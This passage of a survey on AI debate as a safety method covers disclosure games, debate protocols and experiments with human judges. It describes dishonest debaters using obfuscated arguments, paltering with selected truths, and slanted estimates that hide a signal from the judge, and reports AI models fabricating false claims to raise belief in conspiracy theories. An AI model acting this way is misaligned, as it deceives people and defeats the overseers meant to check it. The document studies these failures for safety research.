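In the encyclopedia's modern example, the respondent agrees to uphold the statement that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania. The opponent proposes that Atlanta lies south of the Mason–Dixon Line, the boundary along Pennsylvania's southern edge. This is true and nothing so far contradicts it, so the respondent concedes it. He must then also concede that the capital of Pennsylvania lies south of the line. If the opponent had proposed these statements in the opposite order, the respondent would have had to deny both. His answers are consistent in either case. Burley's rules never force a respondent to concede inconsistent statements, so a skilled one can uphold a false statement for as long as the opponent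 continues.

Roger Swyneshed, writing in the early 1330s, required even less consistency than this. Under his rules, a respondent judged each new statement only against the original one and ignored his answers in between. If a respondent sitting in Oxford had agreed to uphold "you are in Rome or you are running", he would be correct to concede that statement, and also to concede that he was not in Rome and that he was not running.

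The participants in these disputations were not trying to find out whether the position was true, and the respondent was not deceiving anyone. Historians still disagree about what the exercise was for. Some think it trained students to keep their commitments consistent, and others see it as an ancestor of the modern thesis defence.

The opponent had one powerful move against a respondent who knew that the original statement was false. He could propose "Either Atlanta is not the capital of Pennsylvania, or the Moon is made of cheese". The respondent knows that the first half is true, so he has to concede the whole. This and the original statement together imply that the Moon is made of cheese, so he has to concede that too. The opponent can lead him in this way to any statement compatible with the original one, including some that any judge would recognise as false.

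But this works only because Burley's rules require the respondent to answer truthfully whenever the original statement leaves the matter open. A dishonest debater has no such duty and can deny the opponent's either-or statement. The liar can then consistently maintain that Atlanta is the capital and the Moon is made of rock.

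## What a debater can do with true statements alone

A ban on forging evidence is much easier to enforce than a ban on ruling out the truth. A referee can confirm that a quotation appears in a document, or that a pixel has the colour a debater reports, without knowing the answer to the question. But debaters can still keep quiet about anything that hurts their case. The digit game and Kovařík and Carey's feature debates used this rule, and a debater with a false answer could still win in either. Economists have studied the same rule since the 1980s, with lobbyists and courts in mind. Much of their work concerns what a judge should conclude from omissions.

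### Treating silence as an admission

Suppose an engineer has run ten equally important safety tests on a bridge, which passed six of them. She wants the judge to think the bridge is safe, and she can withhold results but not fake them, so she shows only the six passes. A trusting judge sees no failures and concludes that the bridge is in excellent condition. A sceptical judge counts every missing test as a failure and reaches the correct score of six out of ten. Hiding any of the passes as well would only lower that score.

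The sceptical judge has to know how many tests there are, what the engineer wants, and that the engineer has all the results. A judge who has never heard of the tenth test can't hold its absence against the engineer. If the engineer never ran that test, a judge who assumes she is hiding a bad result marks the bridge down without good reason.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the judge reasons strategically and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want. If the judge lacks this knowledge or can't reason this way, competition is generally not enough. Two contractors who both want the bridge declared safe will hide the same four failures. Even rival painkiller makers,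 who will point out each other's faults, won't mention a side effect that both drugs have.

Competition helps the judge much more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Milgrom and Roberts found that it can then reduce or even remove the judge's need for prior knowledge and scepticism. If an opponent has the same ten results and wants the bridge declared unsafe, he will show the four failures. The judge then has all ten results without needing to know how many there were or to suspect anyone of hiding some. The parties' interests are opposed in this way in a zero-sum debate, because any fact that hurts one side helps the other.

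This is a strong argument for debate over a single adviser, but it assumes that both debaters have the evidence and that revealing it is not costly. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when disclosing evidence is costly, a judge can be worse off with an extra informed party. Under some conditions, each party then discloses less when it expects the other to disclose more. The opposite happens when hiding or falsifying information is costly instead.

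The argument also assumes that there is time to show everything.

### Room for only two facts

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, asked how a judge should decide after hearing only some of the facts. In their model, five facts of equal weight bear on a question, and the right answer is the one that at least three of them favour. In the holiday debate, the five facts could be whether Alaska or Bali is better on flights, price, food, scenery and safety. Alice and Bob know all five and the judge knows none. Each debater may state only facts that favour their own side, nobody can lie, and the judge hears two facts in total. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of facts, and the aim is to find the rule that gives the wrong verdict in the fewest.

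Suppose that only Alice speaks, and that she wins if she can name any two points on which Alaska is better. She then wins wrongly whenever Alaska is better on exactly two points, which happens in 10 of the 32 cases. The judge can reduce these mistakes by putting flights, price and food in one group and scenery and safety in another, and requiring both of Alice's points to come from the same group. When Alaska is better on three or more points, at least two of them share a group, so Alice never loses when she is right. When it is better on exactly two, they share a group in only four cases, and she wins wrongly in those. With a single speaker, no rule leads to fewer than four mistakes.

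If Alice and Bob each state one fact at the same time, the best rule does slightly worse, with the equivalent of five mistakes. (In ten cases the verdict is a coin toss, and each counts as half a mistake.) The best result comes from letting Bob reply to Alice, but only if the judge follows a peculiar rule:

| Alice says Alaska is better on | Bob wins only by saying Bali is better on |
|---|---|
| flights | price |
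| price | food or safety |
| food | scenery |
| scenery | price or safety |
| safety | flights or scenery |

Suppose Alaska is better on flights, scenery and safety, so Alice is right. If she opens with flights, Bob answers with price and wins. If she opens with safety, Bob can beat that only with flights or scenery, and Bali is worse on both, so she wins. The rule picks the wrong winner in only three cases. Alice wins when she should lose if Alaska is better only on flights and price, or only on food and scenery. She loses when she should win if Alaska is better only on flights, food and safety.

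Under this rule, equally important facts don't cancel out. If Alice says flights and Bob answers with food, Alice wins, but she also wins if she says food and he answers with flights. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their model has this property. Bob loses when he answers flights with food because his answer reveals that he could not answer with price. The judge therefore learns about a third fact from a debate that allows only two.

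People seem to read replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to imagine rebutting evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok. They had equally good evidence that it had improved in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels, but could mention only one of these cities. Half chose Manila, the closest to Bangkok, and no other city got more than 21%. Distance is irrelevant to the question, but answering Bangkok with Cairo sounds like an admission that education has got worse in Manila too.

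| Rule | Wrong verdicts in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| One speaker, any two favourable facts | 10 |
| One fact and a reply from the same group | 7 |
| One fact each at the same time, best rule | 5 |
| One speaker, two facts from the same group | 4 |
| One fact and a reply, best rule | 3 |

With the best rules, having an opponent prevents one mistake in 32 cases. That small gain depends on a rule that few judges would think of and that is hard to put into words. Glazer and Rubinstein expect real rules to use simple categories, such as whether a city is in the Far East. If the facts are split into two such groups and Bob has to reply from the same group as Alice's fact, the judge makes seven mistakes, compared with four when there is a single speaker and the same two groups. If the judge announces no rule and decides freely at the end, the best rule is one equilibrium of the game, but in another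 the debaters go through the facts in a fixed order and the judge again makes seven mistakes.

Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a debate with no mistakes. Alice names three points on which she claims Alaska is better, without proving any of them, and Bob wins if he can show that Bali is better on one of them. If Alice is right, she can name three true points and Bob has no answer. If she is wrong, at least one of her points is false. As in the prime-counting game, the judge needs to see only one proven fact, because Alice has made a claim that one fact can refute. But Bob must know which point is false, and an obfuscated argument keeps him from knowing this.

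Allowing false claims eliminates the judge's mistakes, but so does forbidding lies and letting Alice concede a point to Bob instead of claiming one for herself. Much of the trouble therefore comes from letting debaters state only facts that help them.

### True evidence for a false conclusion

Real judges often have no rule for interpreting a debater's silence, and they may not notice it. Omissions can mislead even when every statement is true. Someone who reads that a minister has cancelled a trip, and then that a hospital has closed a ward to visitors, may conclude that the minister is ill, though neither report mentions an illness. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "local truth" to mean that each piece of evidence is correct, and "global lie" to mean that the pieces together make a false explanation seem more likely than the true one.

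Hu and colleagues tested 14 language models on true social-media posts about real news events, selected and arranged to suggest a false rumour. On average, the commercial models accepted the false explanation 74.4% of the time and the openly available ones 70.6%. More reasoning did not reliably help, and two open models did slightly worse when asked to reason step by step. However, the most recent commercial model tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted the false explanation least often, at 42.4%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation left out the people who would dispute such a story on a real platform. It therefore measures how well selected truths work when nobody has the job of supplying the missing facts.

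Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) directly compared true and false conclusions, with human judges, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Their four studies involved 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and anyone who answered below 25 or above 75 was excluded. An AI model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, after which the participant rated their belief again. A fact-checking model classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for the theory nearly always meant defending a falsehood.

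In the first two studies, the model was allowed to invent evidence. In the third, it was told to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Model and instructions | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards, free to invent evidence | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o, free to invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 |
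| Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.55 | −10.98 |

When the model could lie, truth had no clear advantage, since the average effects of arguing for and against the theory did not differ statistically significantly in either study. Arguments against the theory produced more very large changes in the first study, where they moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. But participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative.

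The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by about two-thirds but barely changed the effect of arguing against it. Comparing the studies is a little risky, because Costello and colleagues recruited the participants separately, and those in the third study were about eleven years younger on average. The comparison within the third study doesn't have this problem, because they randomly assigned which side each participant heard.

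Some of the reduction came from the model changing sides. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the effect that standard GPT-4o had when free to invent evidence. When only these conversations are counted, the model's advantage when arguing against a theory shrinks to about three points.

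The accuracy rule helped the truth, but a persuader could still mislead people while following it. A few false claims got through, as the fact-checking model rated 5.9% of the claims made for the theories as false, down from 22.8% in the second study. These probably don't explain the whole effect, because belief in the theory rose by 5.1 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues attribute this to "paltering", which means using true statements to create a false impression, for instance by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. The liars in the physics debates did something similar with the melting ice cube.

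The rule also worked only because GPT-4o mostly obeyed it. In the fourth study, four newer models again had permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points, and between 41% and 89% of their claims supporting the theories were false. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, so belief fell by 14 points.

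None of these conversations had an opposing debater. Like consultancy, they show what a judge believes after hearing one side, not who would have won a debate. The closest thing to a reply came afterwards, when participants who had heard arguments for a theory learned that the AI might have misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. That is encouraging for the honest side, but the first AI could not respond, and participants already had reason to distrust it.

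### What the judge learns besides the verdict

An honest opponent has a reason to supply missing context when it bears on the verdict, but gains nothing by correcting a misleading impression about some other question. In an example from Holland and colleagues, a debater can prove that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance was the cause. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also forms an opinion about who is to blame, which was not the question being debated.

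Even a simple search can give a debater a choice between correct answers. Suppose a debater has to find one marked item in a long list, and any marked item is a correct answer. If three-quarters of the marked items are in the first half of the list, a marked item chosen at random will come from that half three times out of four, so the answer also carries information about where the others are. A debater who searches one half slightly more often than the other can send a signal of its own without ever giving a wrong answer.

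Holland and colleagues then analyse a form of debate with cross-examination in which one debater estimates the probability of each step in a computation and the other can challenge any estimate. The first debater shifts every estimate by a small amount Δ, up or down depending on the answer to a hidden question. Its chance of winning barely changes as long as

Δ < 1/(16*d*),

where *d* is at least 150, and larger if small errors have a big effect on the computation's result. Over *T* rounds, the information about the hidden question grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T* until it levels off.

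With *d* at 150, the shift must stay below 1/2,400, and Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. The guarantee therefore matters for debates about very long computations but has little bearing on a few short speeches. Debaters using ordinary language can also shift their emphasis by far more than 1/2,400. The analysis measures how much the transcript reveals about the hidden question, not how far it misleads the judge.

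As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge either a single bad estimate or a persistent slant across the last *W* rounds. The second kind of challenge catches shifts about √*W* times smaller, so a window of 100 rounds catches shifts about a tenth of the size. A debater with a true claim and no slant still wins at least 60% of the time, while one whose slant is large enough to detect wins at most once in 150 debates. However, the judge has to check every round in the window instead of just one. The test also measures only the average shift, so a debater who alternated between shifting up and down might still pass it.

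## Protocols that make a false claim checkable

Rules about evidence don't help an honest debater who knows an argument is false but can't find the flaw. Between 2023 and 2026, computer scientists designed three protocols for this situation. In each, Alice defends an answer and Bob tests her case. Either may be dishonest, so the rules must let an honest Alice win and let an honest Bob stop a lying Alice.

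### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, do without recursion:

1. Alice writes out her whole argument, in steps small enough for a person to judge.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else. If it is right, Alice wins, and if it is wrong, Bob wins.

Hiding a flaw among many steps no longer works, because Bob can evaluate every step. He may have to check them all, but no check is harder than predicting what a person would say about one step. For an argument of *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, which is only slightly more than working through the argument without an opponent. This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The judge's work stays the same however long the argument is. The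 protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater.

The researchers had in mind tasks like drafting contracts. A misplaced comma in a contract can cost millions, but no developer can pay lawyers to read every contract a model writes in training. Under the protocol, a lawyer would read only the disputed sentence.

The theory treats human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. The debaters use their training to predict the oracle's answers, and only the judge's own questions count as human effort.

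People often disagree, so the full protocol uses probabilities. In the paper's example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn and wants to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice says there is a 75% chance that a rater would find a clear flaw in one study. If Bob disputes this, human raters check the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

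The protocol also guards against a dishonest debater who simulates the weather and picks improbable outcomes one plausible step at a time. A copy of each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part. An event happens if the result is below its stated probability. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3, so an event with a stated probability of 40% happens. The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is, so neither side can steer it.

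Small errors in the probabilities can still add up over a long argument, so the theorem covers only arguments whose conclusion shifts by at most *K* times as much as the individual judgements do. Even when *K* is 1, Alice's stated probability has to be accurate to about 1/600, and checking this takes millions of ratings of the disputed step. The theorem guarantees that this number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it is already too large for any experimenter to run such a debate with people.

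A more basic limit is that a complete argument in human-sized steps has to exist and be short enough to write. The PSPACE theorem also covers exponentially long arguments, so doubly-efficient debate can settle fewer problems. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that a translation of AI reasoning into human steps should exist and be at most polynomially longer, because human judgement is itself a computation. That can still be far too long to write. For example, a model may have learned a quick rule of thumb whose full justification is about as long as all the text it was trained on.

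*Debate is efficient with your time* uses the same scheme to limit how much the judge must read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the judge reads about 20 bits for a question a million bits long. They also prove that a judge who checks at random, and may be wrong up to a third of the time, must still read about 17. These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and the researchers leave open whether the numbers hold for weaker ones. The debaters' computing power is therefore a bigger obstacle than the judge's reading time.

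### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues brought recursion back with prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true, not which one is false. Alice then has to show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives the probability that the claim in question is true.
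2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also divides the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The rules compare what these new probabilities imply about the claim with Bob's earlier figure. Alice scores if he was wrong in the direction she named.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and the debate continues on that one.
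6. At the last level, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and the rules compare Bob's probability with this verdict.

If *p* is Bob's earlier probability and *m* is what his new estimates imply, Alice's average score for the round is

*a* × (*m* − *p*) × the stake,

where *a* is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob scores the negative of this. If Bob gave the claim 90% and his new estimates imply 60%, an Alice who said "too high" earns 0.3 of the stake. She also gets a small payment at the start if Bob's first estimate supports her answer.

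Now let Alice use an obfuscated argument with ten sub-claims, all of which must hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the main claim is certainly false and that each sub-claim is equally likely to be the culprit, which makes each of them 90% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent, so Alice earns nothing from comparing them. She then has to pick a sub-claim without knowing which is false. If she says that Bob's 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 whenever the sub-claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false, for an average of

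0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" also yields zero on average. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to guess which sub-claim was false and would usually have lost. Under these rules, Alice loses because neither debater can find the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing code that a programmer has written as one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but neither the reviewer nor the programmer can say where. The reviewer can still report low confidence in each part, and the programmer can raise that confidence by adding tests.

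#### Why honest arguments have to be stable

A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against an honest Alice. This time all ten sub-claims are true, but Bob still says that the main claim is false and that each sub-claim is 90% likely. His estimates are as consistent as before. Alice knows the answers, so she can pick any sub-claim, say "too low" and gain 0.1. But she can show only that Bob was slightly wrong about one sub-claim, even though he was completely wrong about the main claim. If each sub-claim depends on ten more, Bob can reduce his error to 0.01 at the next level.

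The protocol therefore needs Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong,

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ *ρ* × *ε*.

When ten steps must all hold, *ρ* is 10, because a one-in-ten chance of error in each can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false. If *ρ* is 4, a Bob who is completely wrong about the conclusion must be off by at least a quarter on some sub-claim. To make up for the shrinking error, the stakes grow by a factor of *ρ* in each round. An honest Alice is then sure to average at least

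1/*ρ*^(*d* + 1)

over a debate with *d* levels. For three levels this is 1/256 if *ρ* is 4 but 1/10,000 if *ρ* is 10, and a reward that small is hard for training to detect.

An honest Bob can limit a dishonest Alice to almost no reward for any obfuscated argument, whether or not it is stable. Stability separates honest arguments from obfuscated ones by letting an honest Alice earn a larger reward. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe the stability condition as "required for usefulness, but not for safety".

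The first version of the theorem mistakenly defined stability by each sub-claim's probability given the others. The corrected definition uses the overall probability that each sub-claim is wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and became co-authors of the July 2026 version.

#### What Bob has to be able to do

The soundness proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and needs only modestly more computing power than Alice. To construct him, the researchers start with uniform probabilities and adjust them wherever Alice could tell Bob's estimates from the true answers, until she no longer can. Nobody could run this procedure in practice, because each adjustment uses true answers that would take exponential computing power to find. The researchers hope that training will find a similar Bob another way.

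"Modestly more" also depends on how many sub-claims Alice may offer at once. With *q* sub-claims, the bound on Bob's size includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is 64 for two sub-claims but more than a billion for ten. In theory, it is therefore better to use many levels with a few sub-claims each.

Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's essay asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the two are supposed to be the same or similar models, and that the protocol fails if Alice is much stronger. Another commenter noted that a judge could have a systematic bias, such as always finding bad news improbable. Alice could choose sub-claims that exploit the bias, forcing Bob to contradict either the judge or himself. Irving called this a big issue that still needs work.

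Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train such debaters, using small language models (one to eight billion parameters) and multiple-choice questions about long passages. A stronger model judged the final claims. Neither side learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's behaviour barely changed, and its sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

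Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and how training works, though they say the results don't refute the theory. The experiment is weak evidence for such a mismatch. The smallest prover was updated only once every five rounds of training, or about 20 times in all. The estimator was trained to match the judge's verdicts rather than to win the game. The debates were also shallow and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so the experiment didn't test the problem the protocol is meant to solve.

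### Checking a sub-claim at random

In 2026, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen replaced Bob's estimates with a random check. The main example in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* is the one about published papers, where a claim needs the support of a majority. If Alice falsely says that two thirds support it, she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so a random check of one she cited catches her with a chance of at least

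(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

Bob doesn't need to know which papers are bad. The more support Alice claims beyond a bare majority, the easier she is to catch if she is lying:

| Papers Alice cites, out of 99 | Fewest she must have misreported if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a misreported paper |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 60 | 11 | 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 39% |
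| 99 | 50 | 51% |

In the first row, a random check is almost useless, so the protocol also lets Bob win such a debate by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. He doesn't have to find the bad paper, or even show that there is one.

#### Measuring how sensitive an argument is

To apply this to other kinds of argument, Li and colleagues use fractional block sensitivity. They give each sub-claim a weight so that any set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and they make the sum of all the weights as small as possible. That sum is the sensitivity, *ρ*. Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight, so if the conclusion is wrong, he has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of picking a false one. The stability condition in prover-estimator debate uses the same number.

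If 66 of 99 papers are cited, reversing the result takes 17 errors. Each cited paper therefore gets a weight of 1/17, and *ρ* is 66/17, or about 3.9. If every step of an argument must hold, one error is enough, so each step gets a weight of 1 and *ρ* equals the number of steps.

The weights needn't be equal. If Alice's claim also depended on a certain document being genuine, the document would get a weight of 1, because a forgery alone would defeat the claim. The total weight would rise to about 4.9. Bob would check the document about a fifth of the time and a random paper otherwise. He would have about a one-in-five chance of catching a forged document, and the same chance of finding a misreported paper if 17 were misreported.

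The full protocol goes as follows:

1. Alice states her answer, divides the claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. If these don't support her answer under a rule agreed in advance, she loses.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using the weights, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
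4. After *d* levels, the judge checks the last claim directly. Alice wins if she was right about it.

#### Running the debate many times

In a debate with several levels, Bob has to land on a false sub-claim each time. If the sensitivity is at most 4 at every level, he catches a lying Alice with a chance of at least

(1/4)^*d*.

For three levels this is 1/64. The judge would usually miss the lie in one debate, but an honest Alice never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her answer if she loses even once. The chance of catching a liar in *n* runs is at least 1 − (1 − 4^(−*d*))^*n*.

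| Levels | Chance of catching a lie in one run | Runs needed for a 95% chance | Final claims in the full argument, with 99 sub-claims each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 11 | 99 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 47 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 191 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 1/1,024 | 3,067 | about 9.5 billion |

Three levels therefore take 191 short debates, each ending in one check by the judge, instead of almost a million checks. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one check, but the debaters would have to work through the full argument.

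Repeating the debate depends heavily on the judge being consistent. If the judge makes a random mistake in one check out of a hundred, an honest Alice has an 85% chance of losing at least one of 191 debates. The judge could count her losses instead of rejecting her after the first. But a liar might lose only about 2.5% of the debates, compared with 1% for an honest Alice, so telling them apart would take far more debates.

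### A stronger reason to be honest

Prover-estimator debate guarantees honesty at a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player, here Alice, commits to a strategy first and the other, Bob, chooses the best reply. For every dishonest strategy Alice might use, Bob has a reply that lets her gain almost nothing, but it may have to be tailored to that strategy. If training changes how Alice lies, Bob may need to learn a new reply, so the researchers recommend updating Bob several times for each update of Alice. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may still gain by lying about a few.

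In the 2026 protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does. An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument beats every Bob. An honest Bob follows the same instructions against every Alice, and over repeated runs he catches her with high probability on each question where she lies. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable, but their paper contains no training experiment.

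Both protocols accept the same class of arguments, and Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can check them much more cheaply if human judgement remains a black box. This extends the bound they proved for arguments whose steps must all hold. To keep the error rate at or below *ε*, an honest Bob and the judge together must put at least

(1 − 2*ε*) × *ρ*^*d*

questions to human judgement, if the sensitivity is at least *ρ* at every level and each final claim raises a different question. For three levels, a sensitivity of 4 and an error rate of 5%, that is at least 58, compared with the 191 runs in the table.

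A better protocol would have to use something the proof leaves out. Bob could perhaps exploit the limits of Alice's computing power, though nobody has shown how. Another option is to open the black box. Existing theorems allow a single untrusted prover to convince a weak checker of anything in PSPACE, but they need the checker's rules in precise mathematical form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2023 that these theorems fail once a computation may consult a black box, which is why their protocol needed two competing debaters.

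*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives methods that need only one prover in two special cases. In the first, the result survives errors in a small fraction of the judgements, which is a form of stability. In the second, the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. Li and colleagues doubt that methods relying on such a pattern could work for human judgement, because a designer would essentially have to read the code that produces the judgements.

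### True claims with only fragile arguments

Barnes praised the technical work on prover-estimator debate but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Many true claims may have only fragile arguments, and the protocol rejects these claims along with false ones. In the 2025 comments, Barnes wrote that any argument in which errors can accumulate "is out", including a proof that needs every step, and that the protocol doesn't solve the examples that first showed the problem. Barnes also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a little misleading.

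The objection applies equally to the 2026 protocol, although both protocols allow some arguments that need every step. An argument with three steps that must all hold has a sensitivity of only 3, less than that of a two-thirds majority. The problem arises with long arguments. If a thousand such steps were arranged in three levels of ten, Bob's chance of reaching the one false step would still be (1/10)³, or one in a thousand. It would take about 3,000 debates to have a 95% chance of catching the lie, whereas the judge could check all thousand steps directly.

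Irving agreed with Barnes that the result should not change many minds about this. The researchers defend the protocol by arguing that it errs on the safe side, rejecting true claims instead of accepting false ones. Alice needs only one stable argument, however many fragile ones exist, and training would reward her for finding it. The researchers also think people should distrust any conclusion that depends precisely on many uncertain judgements.

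That last point is convincing for questions like whether a drug works, where evidence comes from many noisy studies. It is much less convincing for mathematics, where a proof can be certain even when it depends on thousands of steps all being correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and debate only the rest. This would help with the honest side's argument about RSA-2048, since a computer could check the lemma, but not with the unwieldy trees about icebergs and trains, where many steps were judgements about physics in ordinary language.

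No one knows how many questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote in 2025 that enough independent pieces of evidence can make an argument stable, but the judge then has to know that the evidence is independent. Ten papers that rely on the same faulty data set are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Jacob Pfau, who has also worked on debate with Irving, proposed a test in which debaters argue about whether a textbook's proof uses a particular theorem. The debaters can see the proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a different correct proof, so the honest debater would have to explain why the textbook's author would have preferred the one in the book. Pfau could not say what independent evidence for that preference would look like.

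## Experiments where the judge cannot see the evidence

Pfau's question about the textbook proof resembles a test that researchers have run with people since 2022. Two debaters have read a text that the judge has not, and they quote from it to defend opposite answers to a question. In these early experiments, people wrote most of the arguments in ordinary prose, without recursion or cross-examination, and the only AI debater was a 2023 version of GPT-4.

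The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The stories are invented, so judges can rarely guess an answer from general knowledge. For each question, the researchers kept the right answer and one tempting wrong answer.

### Arguments that did not help

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to defend right and wrong answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus for every judge they persuaded, five times as large if the answer they defended was wrong. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question. They could search the story during that time, so only the time limit kept them from reading all the evidence.

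Some judges saw the story alone, some also saw the writers' quotations, and some saw the arguments as well. The table shows how often the judges were right, grouped by which readers had found the wrong answer tempting in earlier tests.

| What the judge saw | Tempting to hurried readers | Tempting to careful readers | Tempting to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 70.2% | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Story and quotations | 74.0% | 72.3% | 73.3% |
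| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% |

Judges benefited from the quotations but not from the arguments. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Parrish and colleagues noted that the writers had worked independently, so nobody had exposed the flaws in the false arguments. They also disliked the artificial time limit, although judges in a pilot did about equally well with 60, 90 and 120 seconds.

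A second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a rebuttal to each argument. It kept the best 16 of 32 judges, gave them five minutes per judgement and let them abstain. Without arguments, these judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. With arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When abstaining paid more, judges were wrong about 13% of the time whether or not they had read the arguments.

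Poor writing doesn't seem to explain this. The researchers gave the arguments and rebuttals for both sides average ratings above 7 out of 10, and most rebuttals addressed the argument they were meant to answer. Anyone defending a plainly false answer had to lie or take facts out of context, and was at a strong disadvantage. But the two sides were more evenly matched on questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, where both answers were partly defensible. Parrish and colleagues suspect that such questions make reading comprehension especially hard to debate.

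Both studies tested whether arguments add anything to quotations and a quick look at the story. A judge who depends entirely on the debaters may gain more from hearing them argue.

### Longer debates with verified quotations

Michael and colleagues put their judges in that position and let them question the debaters for as long as they liked. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team and six belonged to the research team. A debate went as follows:

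1. The judge says how likely each answer seems.
2. Both debaters write an opening statement of up to 750 characters, without seeing the other's. Up to 250 of these may be quotations.
3. The judge asks questions, updates the probabilities and decides whether to continue.
4. If the debate continues, the debaters reply one after the other, and the judge decides again.

The judge's score was

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

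where *p* is the final probability given to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Judges therefore had a reason to report their real confidence and to stop once they expected to learn little more.

The debaters' software highlighted every passage copied from the story and showed where it came from. A dishonest debater could not change the words of a quotation, but could crop it, describe its context falsely, or leave out the sentence that would have settled the question.

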